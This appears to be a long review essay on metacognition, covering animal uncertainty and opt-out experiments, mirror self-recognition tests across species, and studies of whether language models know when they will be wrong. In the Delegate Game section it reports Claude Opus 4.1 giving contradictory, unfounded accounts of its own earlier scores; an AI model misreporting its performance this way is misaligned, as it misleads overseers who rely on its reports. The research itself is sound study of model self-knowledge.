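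1. A process is metacognitive only if it represents one of the subject's own cognitive processes. Steering that process is not enough. Attention steers perception, and nobody calls attention metacognition.
2. An animal can decline, search and bet well while representing only the world and the likely results of its actions.
3. The best theories of human decision-making suggest that people handle such tasks in the same way.
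4. Success in these tests is therefore no evidence of metacognition.

These behaviours can be explained without assuming that the animal represents its own state of mind. On this account, a macaque facing a hard discrimination appraises a risk: it imagines making each response, expects a dull timeout and prefers to skip the trial. An ape at the tubes is curious, and Carruthers and Williams treat curiosity as an attitude whose content is a question, such as *where the food is*. Missing information triggers the curiosity, but the ape does not have to represent it as missing. Carruthers has also suggested that an uncertain animal may feel anxious and simply react to the anxiety. In a memory test, a monkey expects to succeed if it still has the image in mind and does not if it has lost it. Carruthers and Williams argue that the monkey needs a memory for this but does not need to monitor it. The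 chimpanzee that walks to the dispenser need only judge that the picture it touched was on the screen earlier.

The psychologist Josef Perner distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it. An animal may hesitate, search and bet low because it is uncertain, whether or not it knows that it is uncertain. Better controls against associative learning therefore do not establish that the animal knows.

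Carruthers and Williams offer two pieces of evidence for their view. The first is that capuchins rarely opted out of hard trials when a guess had a 50% chance of being right, but began to do so when the experimenters raised the number of options to six, which cut the success rate of guessing to less than 20%. This fits risk appraisal, but it fits metacognition equally well, because the capuchins, like the rats, had little to gain by opting out when guesses often succeeded.

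The second result is a bigger problem for the other side. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues gave autistic and non-autistic adults a wordless uncertainty test, closely modelled on the animal tests, and another test in which they stated their confidence. If both tests draw on the same self-monitoring, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other, but the correlation between scores was nearly zero in both groups. The autistic participants did as well as the others on the wordless test but worse on the spoken one, where performance was related to the ability to infer what other people are thinking. Carruthers and Williams concede that the two tests might measure separate forms of metacognition, though they see little reason to think so. The result still counts against using people's spoken accounts of the wordless test as a guide to what a monkey is doing in it.

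### Signals from the animal's own processing

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, defends this separate form as procedural metacognition and explains where its feelings come from. An attempt to remember something has features such as how soon an answer starts to come and how many alternatives come with it. Through experience, the subject's brain learns which of these features tend to precede success. Those features then produce a feeling, such as a feeling of knowing, which guides what the subject does next.

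Carruthers holds that the animal's estimate concerns an action and its outcome, while Proust holds that it comes from the animal's own attempt to find the answer. Carruthers could grant that features of that attempt influence the appraisal of risk and still deny that the animal represents anything except the risk. The two would then be describing nearly the same mechanism and disagreeing about what to call it. It is still unknown, however, whether animals have a confidence signal distinct from the knowledge it concerns.

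Experiments on the brains of macaques suggest that they do know their own minds. Miyamoto and colleagues temporarily deactivated parts of the frontal cortex. The monkeys did as well as before on the memory test, but became worse at judging their own answers. When other researchers disrupted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the top and side of the front of the brain, the monkeys' confidence judgements got worse but their accuracy did not. These results count against the claim that a monkey bets well just because it has the memory.

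Carruthers might reply that the disruption damaged the monkeys' ability to weigh risks, but an experiment by Cai and colleagues makes that less likely. The monkeys did not normally use their own reaction times to judge how they had done, but they began to do so when the researchers disrupted this region. They could evidently still base a judgement on a cue, but they seem to have lost the internal signal they usually relied on.

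The signal can also be wrong. Ferrigno and colleagues had macaques match pictures that were high or low in contrast. Contrast changed the monkeys' confidence but not their accuracy, a kind of metacognitive illusion that people also show. Because the monkeys were equally accurate at both levels, the task gave them no reason to learn that one level earned more rewards. Proust's account easily explains the result if contrast affects how smoothly a monkey processes a picture. The monkeys could also have learned outside the laboratory to trust clear views more than murky ones, since clear views are usually more reliable.

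These experiments are good evidence that macaques have a confidence signal that can fail or mislead while what they know stays the same. But the experiments do not meet Perner's challenge, because a monkey could have such a signal and act on it without representing that it is unsure.

### Putting the same standard to people

Young children pass some of the wordless tests but fail when an adult asks them what they know. Proust describes an opt-out test in which children of about three and a half learned pairs of items and could skip questions about them. They were more accurate on the questions they accepted than on the ones they skipped, which the experimenters had them answer later. In another experiment, children of the same age gave unreliable confidence ratings, but they looked longer at the faces expressing high confidence when their answer was right.

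Older children can also fail to report their own ignorance. In the partial ignorance task, a child sees several toys and knows that an adult has put one of them in a box, but doesn't know which one. When asked whether they know what is in the box, children up to about six often say yes. If accurate spoken reports were the only accepted evidence of metacognition, many five-year-olds would be judged to lack it.

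In *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026) suspected that young children often fail to admit ignorance because of how they are asked. In the usual test, an adult who knows the answer quizzes the child. In their version, a partner who had to name a hidden animal to win a sticker asked the child for help. Three-year-olds admitted that they did not know on 81% of trials when they could see only a blur, and on 63% when the box was completely opaque. When they could see the animal clearly, they said they did not know on no more than 3% of trials. In earlier experiments with the usual question, children had admitted ignorance on 22% and 30% of trials.

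Meyer and colleagues think that people may use explicit metacognition first of all to tell others how far to rely on them. Their control only partly supports this. When the experimenter who had hidden the toy asked the question, three-year-olds still admitted ignorance on about 45% of trials, which was not a statistically significant difference from the partner version. Five-year-olds also did worse than three-year-olds in the blurred version, at 61%, which is odd. But the results show how much a child's apparent self-knowledge can depend on how the test is set up, and there is no reason to think animals are less sensitive to that.

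Another experiment suggests a real difference between chimpanzees and children. O'Madagain and colleagues let their subjects choose the larger of two rewards in boxes, then turned the boxes so that lenses made the other reward look larger. Chimpanzees and five-year-olds looked again before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not. When a partner pointed to the other box, children of both ages looked again, but the chimpanzees ignored the disagreement.

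Adult humans may also rely on outward cues, such as their own hesitation. An animal that wavers between two options might learn to opt out whenever it wavers, and some researchers would not call that metacognition because anyone can see the wavering. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* (Allritz, McEwen and Call, 2021) cites an analysis of 4,089 people in which those who took longer to answer reported less confidence. The average correlation was only −0.24, so hesitation can't fully explain how confident people feel. But in other experiments, people drew on their own competing urges to respond when they judged their confidence. A rule that excluded all judgements based on visible cues would exclude some of those judgements too.

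### Capuchins and the present consensus

The capuchin results are hard to reconcile. In one tubes experiment, capuchins looked unnecessarily into transparent tubes and also into bent opaque ones, where looking could not help. When looking took more effort, they looked less often whether or not they had seen the food being placed, while apes and macaques cut back only on unnecessary looks. Yet in a test like the one with the distant dispenser, capuchins' movements reflected whether they had answered correctly, though less precisely than chimpanzees' movements did.

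Jordan and colleagues tested whether capuchins know what information they are missing. Sixteen monkeys had to choose among four cups, only one of which was both open and baited. They first saw the cups, and an experimenter then rearranged them out of sight. On some trials all the cups were open but only one held food, so a monkey needed to crouch and look from below. On others all the cups held food but three had lids, so it needed to stand and look from above. The monkeys peeked more when small screens hid the cups, but they did not choose the viewpoint that suited the trial. Guessing would have been right on 25% of trials. The monkeys picked the right cup on 38% of trials after a useful kind of peek and 34% otherwise, but the difference was not statistically significant.

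Jordan and colleagues conclude that capuchins can detect a gap in their knowledge, perhaps through a feeling of uncertainty, without knowing what would fill it. Even the claim that they detect the gap is shaky. The session with screens always came last, after the monkeys had got used to seeing the cups, so they may have peeked more partly because the screens were new. The peeking also does not meet Hampton's commonly used criterion that a metacognitive response should improve performance on the main task.

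Subias and colleagues rate the evidence for each primate. "High" means success in several kinds of test with suitable controls, and "moderate" means mixed results or only one kind of test.

| Evidence | Primates |
|---|---|
| High | Chimpanzees, orangutans, gorillas, rhesus macaques |
| Moderate | Bonobos, lion-tailed macaques, Japanese macaques, Guinea baboons, tufted capuchins |
| Low | Red-bellied, ring-tailed and ruffed lemurs |

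The ratings partly reflect how much testing each species has had. Bonobos have taken only the tubes task, and the lemurs' rating rests on one experiment. Outside the primates, results depend heavily on the method of testing. In one experiment, ten dogs that had learned to press a lever to choose a box rarely checked the contents first. Belger and Bräuer let 48 dogs look or sniff through a gap in a fence before walking round it, and these dogs checked more often when they had not seen where the reward was. Western scrub jays also looked into tubes more when they were likely to be uncertain, but the one arctic fox that Eaton and colleagues tested did not.

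Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. Carruthers could accept nearly all the experiments behind this consensus and still refuse to call the ability metacognition. If procedural metacognition counts, the evidence is strongest for rhesus macaques, which have passed several kinds of tests. Researchers have also separated the macaques' confidence from their accuracy. The evidence is slightly weaker for nonhuman great apes because much of it comes from the tubes task, where response competition is hard to rule out. There is still no undisputed evidence of declarative metacognition in any nonhuman animal.

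## What does the mirror test show?

The tests of uncertainty do not show whether any animal has a concept of itself. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup studied that question by showing chimpanzees their reflections. His mark test checks whether an animal reaches for a mark on its body that it can see only in a mirror.

### Gallup's chimpanzees

In *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), Gallup describes keeping young wild-born chimpanzees one at a time in a cage facing a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they bobbed, called and made threats, as they would at a strange chimpanzee. After two or three days they did this less and began using the mirror to examine themselves. They groomed parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see, picked food from between their teeth and made faces.

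Gallup thought this was recognition but doubted that his impressions would persuade anyone else. He therefore anaesthetised each chimpanzee and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. Once the chimpanzee had recovered, he counted how often it touched the marked places, first without the mirror and then with it. The chimpanzees touched the marks more than 25 times as often with the mirror, and some looked at their fingers or smelled them afterwards.

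The chimpanzees were unconscious during the marking, so they could not have learned of the marks by watching Gallup or feeling the brush. The dye had no smell or feel, which Gallup had checked on his own skin. Counting touches without the mirror showed how often a chimpanzee touches its brow and ear anyway, and would also have revealed whether the marks itched. Gallup also marked some chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They treated the reflection as another chimpanzee and ignored their own marks, so seeing a chimpanzee with a red brow is not enough to make a chimpanzee reach for its own. This last control is weak, however, because Gallup tested only two such chimpanzees, for 30 minutes, as Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) point out in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*.

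In 1994 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that the anaesthetic explained the result. If the chimpanzees were still groggy during the count without the mirror, they would have touched their faces more later just because they were waking up. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito reply in *The Mirror Test* that, in that case, touching should have increased gradually and spread over the whole face. Later experiments rule out Heyes's explanation. The chimpanzees were most interested in the marks just after the mirror appeared, and they almost always touched the marked brow and ear, not the unmarked ones. Some experimenters also waited more than a day after the anaesthetic or used none.

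Gallup gave three species of macaque up to three weeks with a mirror, and none of the monkeys used it to inspect themselves or their marks. One crab-eating macaque still showed no convincing sign of self-recognition after more than 2,400 hours of exposure. Yet monkeys can learn to use mirrors for other purposes, such as turning round to find food or a person they see reflected. Gallup concluded that chimpanzees have something monkeys lack. According to Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror?*, his 1970 paper called the chimpanzee result "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form".

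### Dolphins, elephants and magpies

Many chimpanzees fail the test too. Kohda and colleagues collected pass rates for species in which at least one animal is said to have passed:

| Animal | Number tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 97 | About 40% |
| Gorilla | 15 | About 30% |
| Orangutan | 6 | 50% |
| Magpie | 5 | 2 animals |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 4 | All |
| Asian elephant | 3 | 1 animal |
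| Cleaner wrasse, a reef fish | 18 | 17 animals |

Age accounts for some of the failures. *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* (Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün, 2008) describes a large study of chimpanzees in which about 75% of young adults explored themselves at the mirror, but far fewer of the younger and older animals did. Only half of the chimpanzees that clearly explored themselves passed the mark test. A few failures are therefore weak evidence about a species as a whole.

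The dolphin results come from two studies of two animals each. One is from 2001. The other, *Precocious development of self-awareness in dolphins* (Morrison and Reiss, 2018), followed its young dolphins over three years. A dolphin can't touch a mark on its head, so the experimenters looked for movements that would bring the mark into view. Critics objected that it was unclear which movements counted as self-inspection.

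Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, used a simpler measure. They put dye around both eyes of four dolphins and timed how long each dolphin turned each side to the mirror. In the main condition, the dye was yellow around one eye and transparent around the other, so both sides felt the same. Three of the dolphins spent longer at the mirror with a yellow mark than with two transparent ones. The males usually swam past with the right eye towards the mirror, but this preference reversed when the yellow dye was on the left. The fourth, Darwin, turned his yellow side towards the surface of the water, which also reflects, instead of using the mirror to inspect his marks.

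A dolphin might behave the same way if it mistook its reflection for another dolphin with an interesting yellow eye, because the yellow is visible only while the marked side faces the mirror. So Loth and colleagues checked whether two of the dolphins looked longer at a companion with a yellow mark than at one with transparent marks. The two dolphins did not, which makes this explanation less likely, though two animals is a very small sample.

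The evidence that elephants recognize themselves in mirrors comes from one elephant, Happy, later the subject of a court case in New York. She touched her mark in a 2006 experiment, but the two other elephants tested did not. An earlier experiment with two elephants had found no self-recognition, which the 2006 team blamed on the mirror's small size.

Prior and colleagues stuck coloured marks on the throats of five magpies. In control sessions they used a black mark, which was hard to see against the black feathers, or replaced the mirror with a non-reflective plate. Two birds, Gerti and Goldie, tried to reach the mark significantly more often when it was coloured and the mirror was present, and they stopped after removing it. But when other researchers closely replicated the experiment with more magpies, the marked birds directed more behaviour at their own bodies in front of cardboard than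 in front of the mirror. *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* lists negative results for ravens, great tits and several other birds. Vanhooland, Bugnyar and Massen (2020), in *Crows (Corvus corone ssp.) check contingency in a mirror*, found that some crows seemed to test whether the image moved with them, but none tried to reach the mark.

Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) add a more tentative case in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*. Two of their four belugas examined themselves in the mirror, and one of those two passed one of the first in a series of mark tests.

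Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, accept only humans and some great apes as able to recognize themselves in a mirror. They want a reasonable number of animals to pass in repeated studies, preferably by different laboratories, and further experiments to rule out other explanations. The results from the one elephant and two magpies that passed fall well short of this standard.

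### The fish that scraped its throat

The cleaner wrasse lives on coral reefs and eats parasites off larger fish. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, gave ten of these fish a mirror, and seven attacked their reflections. Over the following days the attacks gave way to movements the researchers had never seen the species make, such as swimming upside down towards the mirror. Later the fish spent long periods close to the mirror without attacking.

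The researchers then injected a small brown mark resembling a parasite under the skin. Many fish scrape themselves on rocks or sand to remove parasites. Three of the four fish with a mark on the throat scraped it, 37 times in all. None of them scraped their throats after an injection of transparent gel, or when they had a brown mark but the mirror was covered. The researchers disregarded scraping by fish with marks on the head, because some of these fish had scraped their faces before receiving a coloured mark.

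Kohda and colleagues argued that if touching the mark counts as a pass for a chimpanzee, scraping it should count for a fish. They did not conclude that the fish were self-aware, and argued that a fish might register the reflection as its own body without being aware of itself. If so, a pass by a fish or a chimpanzee is weaker evidence of self-awareness than Gallup thought.

Gallup denied that the wrasse had passed the test. In an interview with National Geographic, he suggested that the wrasse took the reflection for another fish and scraped its own throat to draw that fish's attention to a parasite. De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, objected instead that the gel probably irritated the fish. The transparent injection showed that irritation alone did not cause scraping, but irritation combined with the sight of a mark might. He also found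 the scraping less convincing than a chimpanzee's varied exploration with its fingers, because many fish scrape themselves in the same way without a mirror.

The team's 2022 experiments addressed most of these objections. All 14 fish that took the standard test scraped a brown throat mark, but only when they could see the mirror. Six of them also received blue and green marks and never scraped those. An injection presumably feels much the same whatever its colour, so irritation combined with the sight of any spot can't explain the scraping. Six other fish received a deeper injection, and they scraped about equally often with and without the mirror. This suggests that fish don't need to see a mark to scrape it if they can clearly feel it.

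The researchers also let six marked fish see one another through glass. All six had already passed the mirror test, but none scraped its throat during two hours beside a marked neighbour. This counts heavily against Gallup's explanation, since a fish that scrapes to alert others should also scrape when it sees a real fish with an apparent parasite. It also weakens de Waal's, because these fish had been injected and saw a brown mark.

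Kohda and colleagues also marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror. Five scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing one, though less often than fish with mirror experience did. By contrast, Gallup's two chimpanzees without mirror experience had ignored their marks. Kohda and colleagues acknowledged that sceptics could use the fish result as evidence that scraping has nothing to do with self-recognition.

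### Photographs and falling shrimp

A photograph doesn't move, so a fish can't recognise itself in one by noticing that the image moves when it does. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) showed photographs to ten wrasse before and after the fish had lived with a mirror and passed the mark test. Beforehand, the fish attacked pictures of themselves and of strangers about equally. Afterwards, they averaged about 20 attacks on a stranger's picture in five minutes and 1.4 on their own. When the researchers combined the two pictures, the fish rarely attacked their own face on a stranger's body but did attack a stranger's face on their own body.

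By then each fish had seen its own face in the mirror for days, so it might have left the photograph alone because it saw a familiar, harmless fish. To check this, the team compared how each fish responded to photographs of its own face and of a familiar neighbour's. The fish attacked the neighbour's face about six times as often as their own, though less often than a stranger's. This weakens the familiarity explanation but might not rule it out, because the face in the mirror was perhaps more familiar than any neighbour's.

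The last photographic test is better evidence. Eight unmarked fish each saw a photograph of itself with a brown mark on the throat, and six scraped their own throats. None did so when shown an unmarked photograph of itself or a marked photograph of a familiar fish. These fish had no injection to feel, so de Waal's objection doesn't apply. But the numbers are small. One fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three fish scraped only once.

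Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, again tested fish that had been marked before they had seen a mirror. This time six of nine scraped within two hours. The team had found early scraping puzzling in 2022, but now took it to show that the fish recognised themselves quickly and must already have been self-aware. They had once thought that upside-down swimming and similar movements were a step towards recognition. They now think the fish recognise themselves first and then use these movements to explore the mirror.

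This interpretation depends on treating a fish's first scrape as the moment of recognition. If a scrape can have another cause, the first one can't be used to divide behaviour into "before" and "after" recognition. Sogawa's explanation of the speed also raises de Waal's objection again. In Osaka Metropolitan University's *Cleaner fish show intelligence typical of mammals* (2026), Sogawa says the fish were probably aware of something unusual on their bodies, which the mirror then let them see. In 2022 the team had argued that the mark was unlikely to hurt or itch.

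On the third and fourth days, three of the fish also did something new: they picked up pieces of shrimp, carried them upwards, dropped them beside the mirror and followed them down, touching the glass with their mouths. Sogawa and colleagues think the fish were testing how the mirror reflects things other than themselves. That is plausible, but the team watched only five fish without a mirror, for two hours, which is too short to establish how often wrasse drop food when no mirror is present. An animal could also learn how a mirror works without recognising itself, as Gallup thinks monkeys do.

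The wrasse results are now more extensive than those for elephants or magpies, and I would not dismiss them just because the wrasse is a fish.

All four papers come from the same group in Osaka, though, so they do not meet Gallup and Anderson's preference for replication by different laboratories.

### Trained passes and uninformative failures

An animal can pass the mark test because people have trained it in the separate skills the test requires. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at dots on their own feathers and, separately, to use a mirror to find things. They then put a dot on a pigeon's belly and fitted a bib so that the bird could see the dot only in the mirror. The pigeon pecked towards the dot only when the mirror was there.

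Gallup and colleagues compare this training to teaching people the answers to an IQ test. They add that the pigeons never used the mirror to preen and that others had struggled to repeat the result. But *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* describes later experiments by Uchino and Watanabe in which pigeons again pecked at marks on their bodies after training with food. The IQ comparison is fair, but it implies that touching the mark is not enough evidence of self-recognition. An experimenter also needs to know how the animal came to do it and what else it does at the mirror.

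Monkeys can also pass after training. De Waal describes an experiment in which researchers made rhesus monkeys face a mirror, shone painful lasers on their faces and rewarded them with food. After thousands of trials, the monkeys touched dye marks on themselves, but they also touched marks on walls and on other monkeys. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (Rajala et al., 2010) reports that monkeys without such training used a mirror to groom around surgical implants on their heads. De Waal thinks that feeling the implants while seeing them helped the monkeys connect the image with their own bodies, in a way that a purely visual mark does not.

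An animal that recognises itself may still fail the test because it doesn't care about a spot of dye. Every wrasse would have failed if the Osaka team had used only blue and green marks. Children are more likely to pass if they first help clean a similar spot off a doll, presumably because they then see the spot as something to remove.

Experimenters can check whether an animal is indifferent to marks by putting a second one where the animal can see it directly, such as on the wrist or belly. Monkeys that ignore a mark on the face do touch these visible marks, so lack of interest doesn't easily explain their failure. *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* reports the same pattern in gorillas. Avoiding eye contact alone doesn't explain the monkeys' failure either, because they still don't inspect themselves when angled mirrors make eye contact impossible.

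The mirror test may be unsuitable for animals that rely on smell. De Waal cites an experiment in which dogs sniffed their own urine for longer when it carried an added odour. They also sniffed this mixture for longer than the added odour alone, so novelty can't fully explain their interest. The result suggests that dogs notice a change in their own scent, although the experiment doesn't require them to find a mark on their own bodies, as the mirror test requires of chimpanzees.

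De Waal concludes that self-awareness comes in degrees and that the mark test has encouraged people to divide animals into those that have it and those that don't. A robin may keep attacking its reflection, while cats and dogs soon learn to ignore theirs. Capuchin monkeys fail the mark test, but in one experiment females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflections as with an unfamiliar monkey. They evidently did not treat the reflection as an ordinary stranger. De Waal adds that every animal needs some sense of its own body. A monkey, for example, must judge whether a branch will bear its weight.

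Gallup and colleagues reply that decades of experiments with longer exposure, earlier exposure and different mirrors have not produced convincing self-recognition in monkeys. This is good evidence that monkeys and chimpanzees differ, but it doesn't show that they differ in whether they have a self-concept.

### Three readings of a pass

Gallup and colleagues argue that an animal can't work out whose reflection it sees unless it already has a sense of self. They also think that an animal aware of its own mental states can use them to infer what others know or want, so species that fail the mirror test should lack this ability, known as mindreading. They cite evidence that children begin to show concern for others and to use personal pronouns at around the age when they recognise themselves. But a lot changes in a child's second year, so these abilities could appear together without depending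 on one another. Kohda and colleagues point out that some kinds of brain damage stop adults from recognising themselves in mirrors without impairing their mindreading, so what the test requires seems to be separable from mindreading.

On a more modest reading, passing the test requires only awareness of one's body. A chimpanzee feels its arm go up and sees an arm go up in the mirror at the same moment. Because the two match, it treats the image as showing its own body, and a mark on the image's brow as a mark on its own. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* calls this kinaesthetic visual matching and notes that it requires vision, a sense of one's own posture and movement, and the ability to notice that the two match. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* likewise suggests that passing requires awareness of one's body as a persisting object, a form of bodily self-awareness.

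A third interpretation is that the animal has only learned to use the mirror as a tool. Epstein's pigeon had learned to peck at dots on its body and to use reflections to find things. It could combine these two habits without recognizing the bird in the mirror as itself.

Training history helps to separate learned mirror use from the other two readings. If an animal has learned only a routine, it should fail when the mark is on a new part of its body, and it should have no reason to examine itself when there is no mark. Chimpanzees use mirrors to look into their mouths and inspect injuries on their backs without any reward from an experimenter, which is hard to explain as a narrow habit. Sogawa and colleagues also argue that wrasse recognize themselves too quickly to have learned by association. To support that argument, they would need to know how quickly unmarked wrasse learn about a mirror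 in their first hour or two, a comparison the team called for in 2022.

Tests with still photographs suggest that wrasse can recognize themselves without seeing matching movement at that moment. Kohda and colleagues suspect that the fish first use movement to learn which face is theirs and then remember it. Researchers could test this by showing a fish, on a screen, a marked stranger that copies its every movement. The fish should scrape its own throat if matching movement is enough for recognition, but not if it relies on a remembered face.

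Evidence that chimpanzees' concept of self includes their minds would have to come from other tests. Experimenters could test whether chimpanzees that pass the mirror test are also better than others of the same age at mindreading or at judging what they themselves know. A strong correlation would support Gallup's reading, although general intelligence could also explain it. Until such evidence exists, the safest conclusion is that chimpanzees recognise their own bodies in mirrors, because nothing they do there requires them to think about their own thoughts.

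## Do language models know when they will be wrong?

Researchers can read a language model's uncertainty from its token probabilities, without training it to give a separate "uncertain" response as they do with animals. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues compared these probabilities with how often the answers were right, and found that large models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. For questions without listed options, the team added a second step, which Steyvers and Peters describe. After the model writes an answer, the researchers ask it in a new prompt whether that answer is true, and take the probability it assigns to "true" as its confidence.

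A model can give calibrated probabilities without metacognition. An observer can judge how unsteady a dart thrower's arm is from the spread of a hundred throws, even if the thrower has never noticed. Similarly, a researcher who reads off a model's 70% probability for option A is doing the monitoring for the model. Ordinary training could produce the match between probability and accuracy, because it penalizes a model for putting 97% on tokens that turn up only 70% of the time. The model therefore learns to assign probabilities that roughly reflect how uncertain the next token is.

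Steyvers and Peters compare token probabilities to the behaviour of rats, which wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in a decision. But a waiting rat gives up time because it is confident, whereas a token probability affects only which answer the model gives, unless some related signal also affects whether it answers at all. Asking the model whether its answer is true comes closer to self-evaluation, though the model could judge someone else's answer in the same way. A better test lets the model gain something by acting on its uncertainty.

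### The Delegate Game

Ackerman designed such a test, modelled on the opt-out experiments with animals, and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Seventeen models from 2024 and 2025 played the Delegate Game, which works as follows:

1. The model takes a baseline test, in which it has to answer every question.
2. A new prompt shows it 50 questions from the same set, with its own earlier answers and a mark showing whether a simulated teammate got each question right. It sees no marks for its own answers.
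3. The prompt then adds a new question. The model can answer it or delegate it to the teammate, and its goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.
4. Ackerman checks whether the model kept the questions it had got right in the baseline test and delegated the ones it had got wrong.

The baseline test serves the same purpose as forced trials in animal experiments, with the advantage that a model can answer the same question twice without remembering the first time. Ackerman can therefore estimate how the model would have answered the questions it gave away. The estimate is rough because the models' answers to the questions they kept differed from their baseline answers nearly 30% of the time.

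Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right on its own and its teammate gets 60% right on any selection of them.

| Policy | Model's right answers | Teammate's right answers | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Keep 50 questions at random | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Delegate everything | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Keep the 50 surest and get 35 right | 35 | 30 | 65 |

Keeping questions raises the team's score only if the model gets more than 60% of them right. A model that got 28 of its 50 right would have some sensitivity, because choosing at random would give 25, but the team would score 58, less than the 60 it would get if the model delegated everything. The team score is therefore a harsh measure of metacognition. Ackerman mainly uses the correlation between a model's choices and its baseline results, which is 1 if the model keeps exactly the questions it got right and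 0 if its choices are unrelated to those results. The correlation is 0.4 for the last row of the table.

The correlation could still come from surface cues of difficulty, like the pitch of the dolphin's tones. Ackerman used two sets of questions, one on graduate-level science and one on obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. For each question, Ackerman recorded features such as its topic, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, how hard people had rated it. Where token probabilities were available, the model also estimated what percentage of college-educated people would answer correctly. A partial correlation removes what these features predict and measures the relationship that is left.

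The largest partial correlation across all the models and question sets was 0.3. In the example, an ordinary correlation of 0.3 would mean about 32 or 33 right answers among the 50 kept questions, and a team score of 62 or 63. Many models showed a statistically significant effect, but few showed an effect on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better.

Baseline correctness is an imperfect measure of how sure a model was, because a model can guess correctly by luck. For multiple-choice questions, Ackerman could also use entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when every option has the same share. The partial correlation between baseline entropy and the choice to delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. This is better evidence of an internal signal, which must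 arise earlier in the computation than the token probabilities.

The models also used cues badly. Nearly 30% of the surface features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with *higher* accuracy at baseline. For example, several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often, although they had done better than average on them. Together, the surface features often predicted the models' choices at least as well as the models' own correctness or entropy did.

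Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 helped its team score higher than either partner could have alone, beating the better of the two by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Most teams fell well short of this standard, partly because some models were reluctant to delegate regardless of the teammate's record. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions, but the explanations are hard to trust. It gave its own earlier score as 11 out of 50 in one and 32 out of 50 in another, although it had seen no marks for its answers.

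Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. Compared with their choices in the game, their stated confidence followed the surface cues more closely and, in most cases, baseline entropy less closely. This supports the decision to study what models do instead of what they say about themselves.

### Avoiding an answer one cannot see

A model might sense that it can answer a question without anticipating what its answer will be, just as a person can feel sure of knowing a name without being able to produce it. Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its answer. The prompt repeats a question from the baseline test, states that the model's earlier answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. It does not show the earlier answer, which may actually have been correct. To avoid repeating that answer, the model apparently has to work out what it would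 have said.

Almost any change to a prompt can alter some answers, so Ackerman measured, as a baseline, how often models change their answers when they aren't told to avoid the old ones. In this neutral condition, the prompt includes "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral condition and 50% in the game, the increase is 30 points out of a possible 80, so it scores 0.375. Many recent models scored above zero, but even the best made only about half the changes they should have made.

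A model that cannot anticipate its answer might still change it more often by choosing at random, by picking an option it considers implausible, or by adding noise to its choice. Ackerman compared these strategies with the results of the models that return token probabilities:

- Random choice would give only chance accuracy on questions the model first got wrong. Nearly all the models did better than that.
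- A model that picked implausible options would rarely land on the option it had ranked second at baseline. With three alternatives left, chance is one in three. According to *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the research, GPT-4o moved to its second choice on 43.5% of changed answers to science questions and 73.1% of changed answers to factual ones.
- Added noise would raise the entropy of the model's answers. Entropy rose in Grok 3 and Qwen 3 but not in the GPT models.

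Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both question sets that none of the three strategies could explain. Ackerman takes these results as evidence that the models can model themselves.

A simpler explanation is that the message that an answer was wrong suggests the question has a tempting wrong answer, so a model could move from the most obvious option to the next most obvious without considering what it had said before. A newcomer to the test could do the same. This would also explain why the models changed their answers more often when they had been *less* certain at baseline. Someone who anticipates their own answer should find it easiest to avoid when they are sure what it would be. But if the message merely makes the leading option less attractive, a model will switch more easily when it only slightly preferred that option. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter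 could tell the model that somebody else's answer was wrong and see whether it switches just as often.

### Turning confidence up and down

A correlation between entropy and delegation does not show that confidence causes the decision. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to show causation with a simpler opt-out test. They gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, first with four options and then with a fifth option to abstain.

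GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain by choosing a fifth option, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. This was a small gain, because a model with perfect sensitivity could have abstained on as many questions and got all the rest right. Still, GPT-4o tended to abstain on questions where its confidence in the first round had been lower. Confidence had about ten times as strong an effect on abstention as each of the alternatives the researchers tested. These included the question's wording, the availability of relevant documents and the question's average difficulty, which they measured by running GPT-4o on each question 20 times with the options in different positions.

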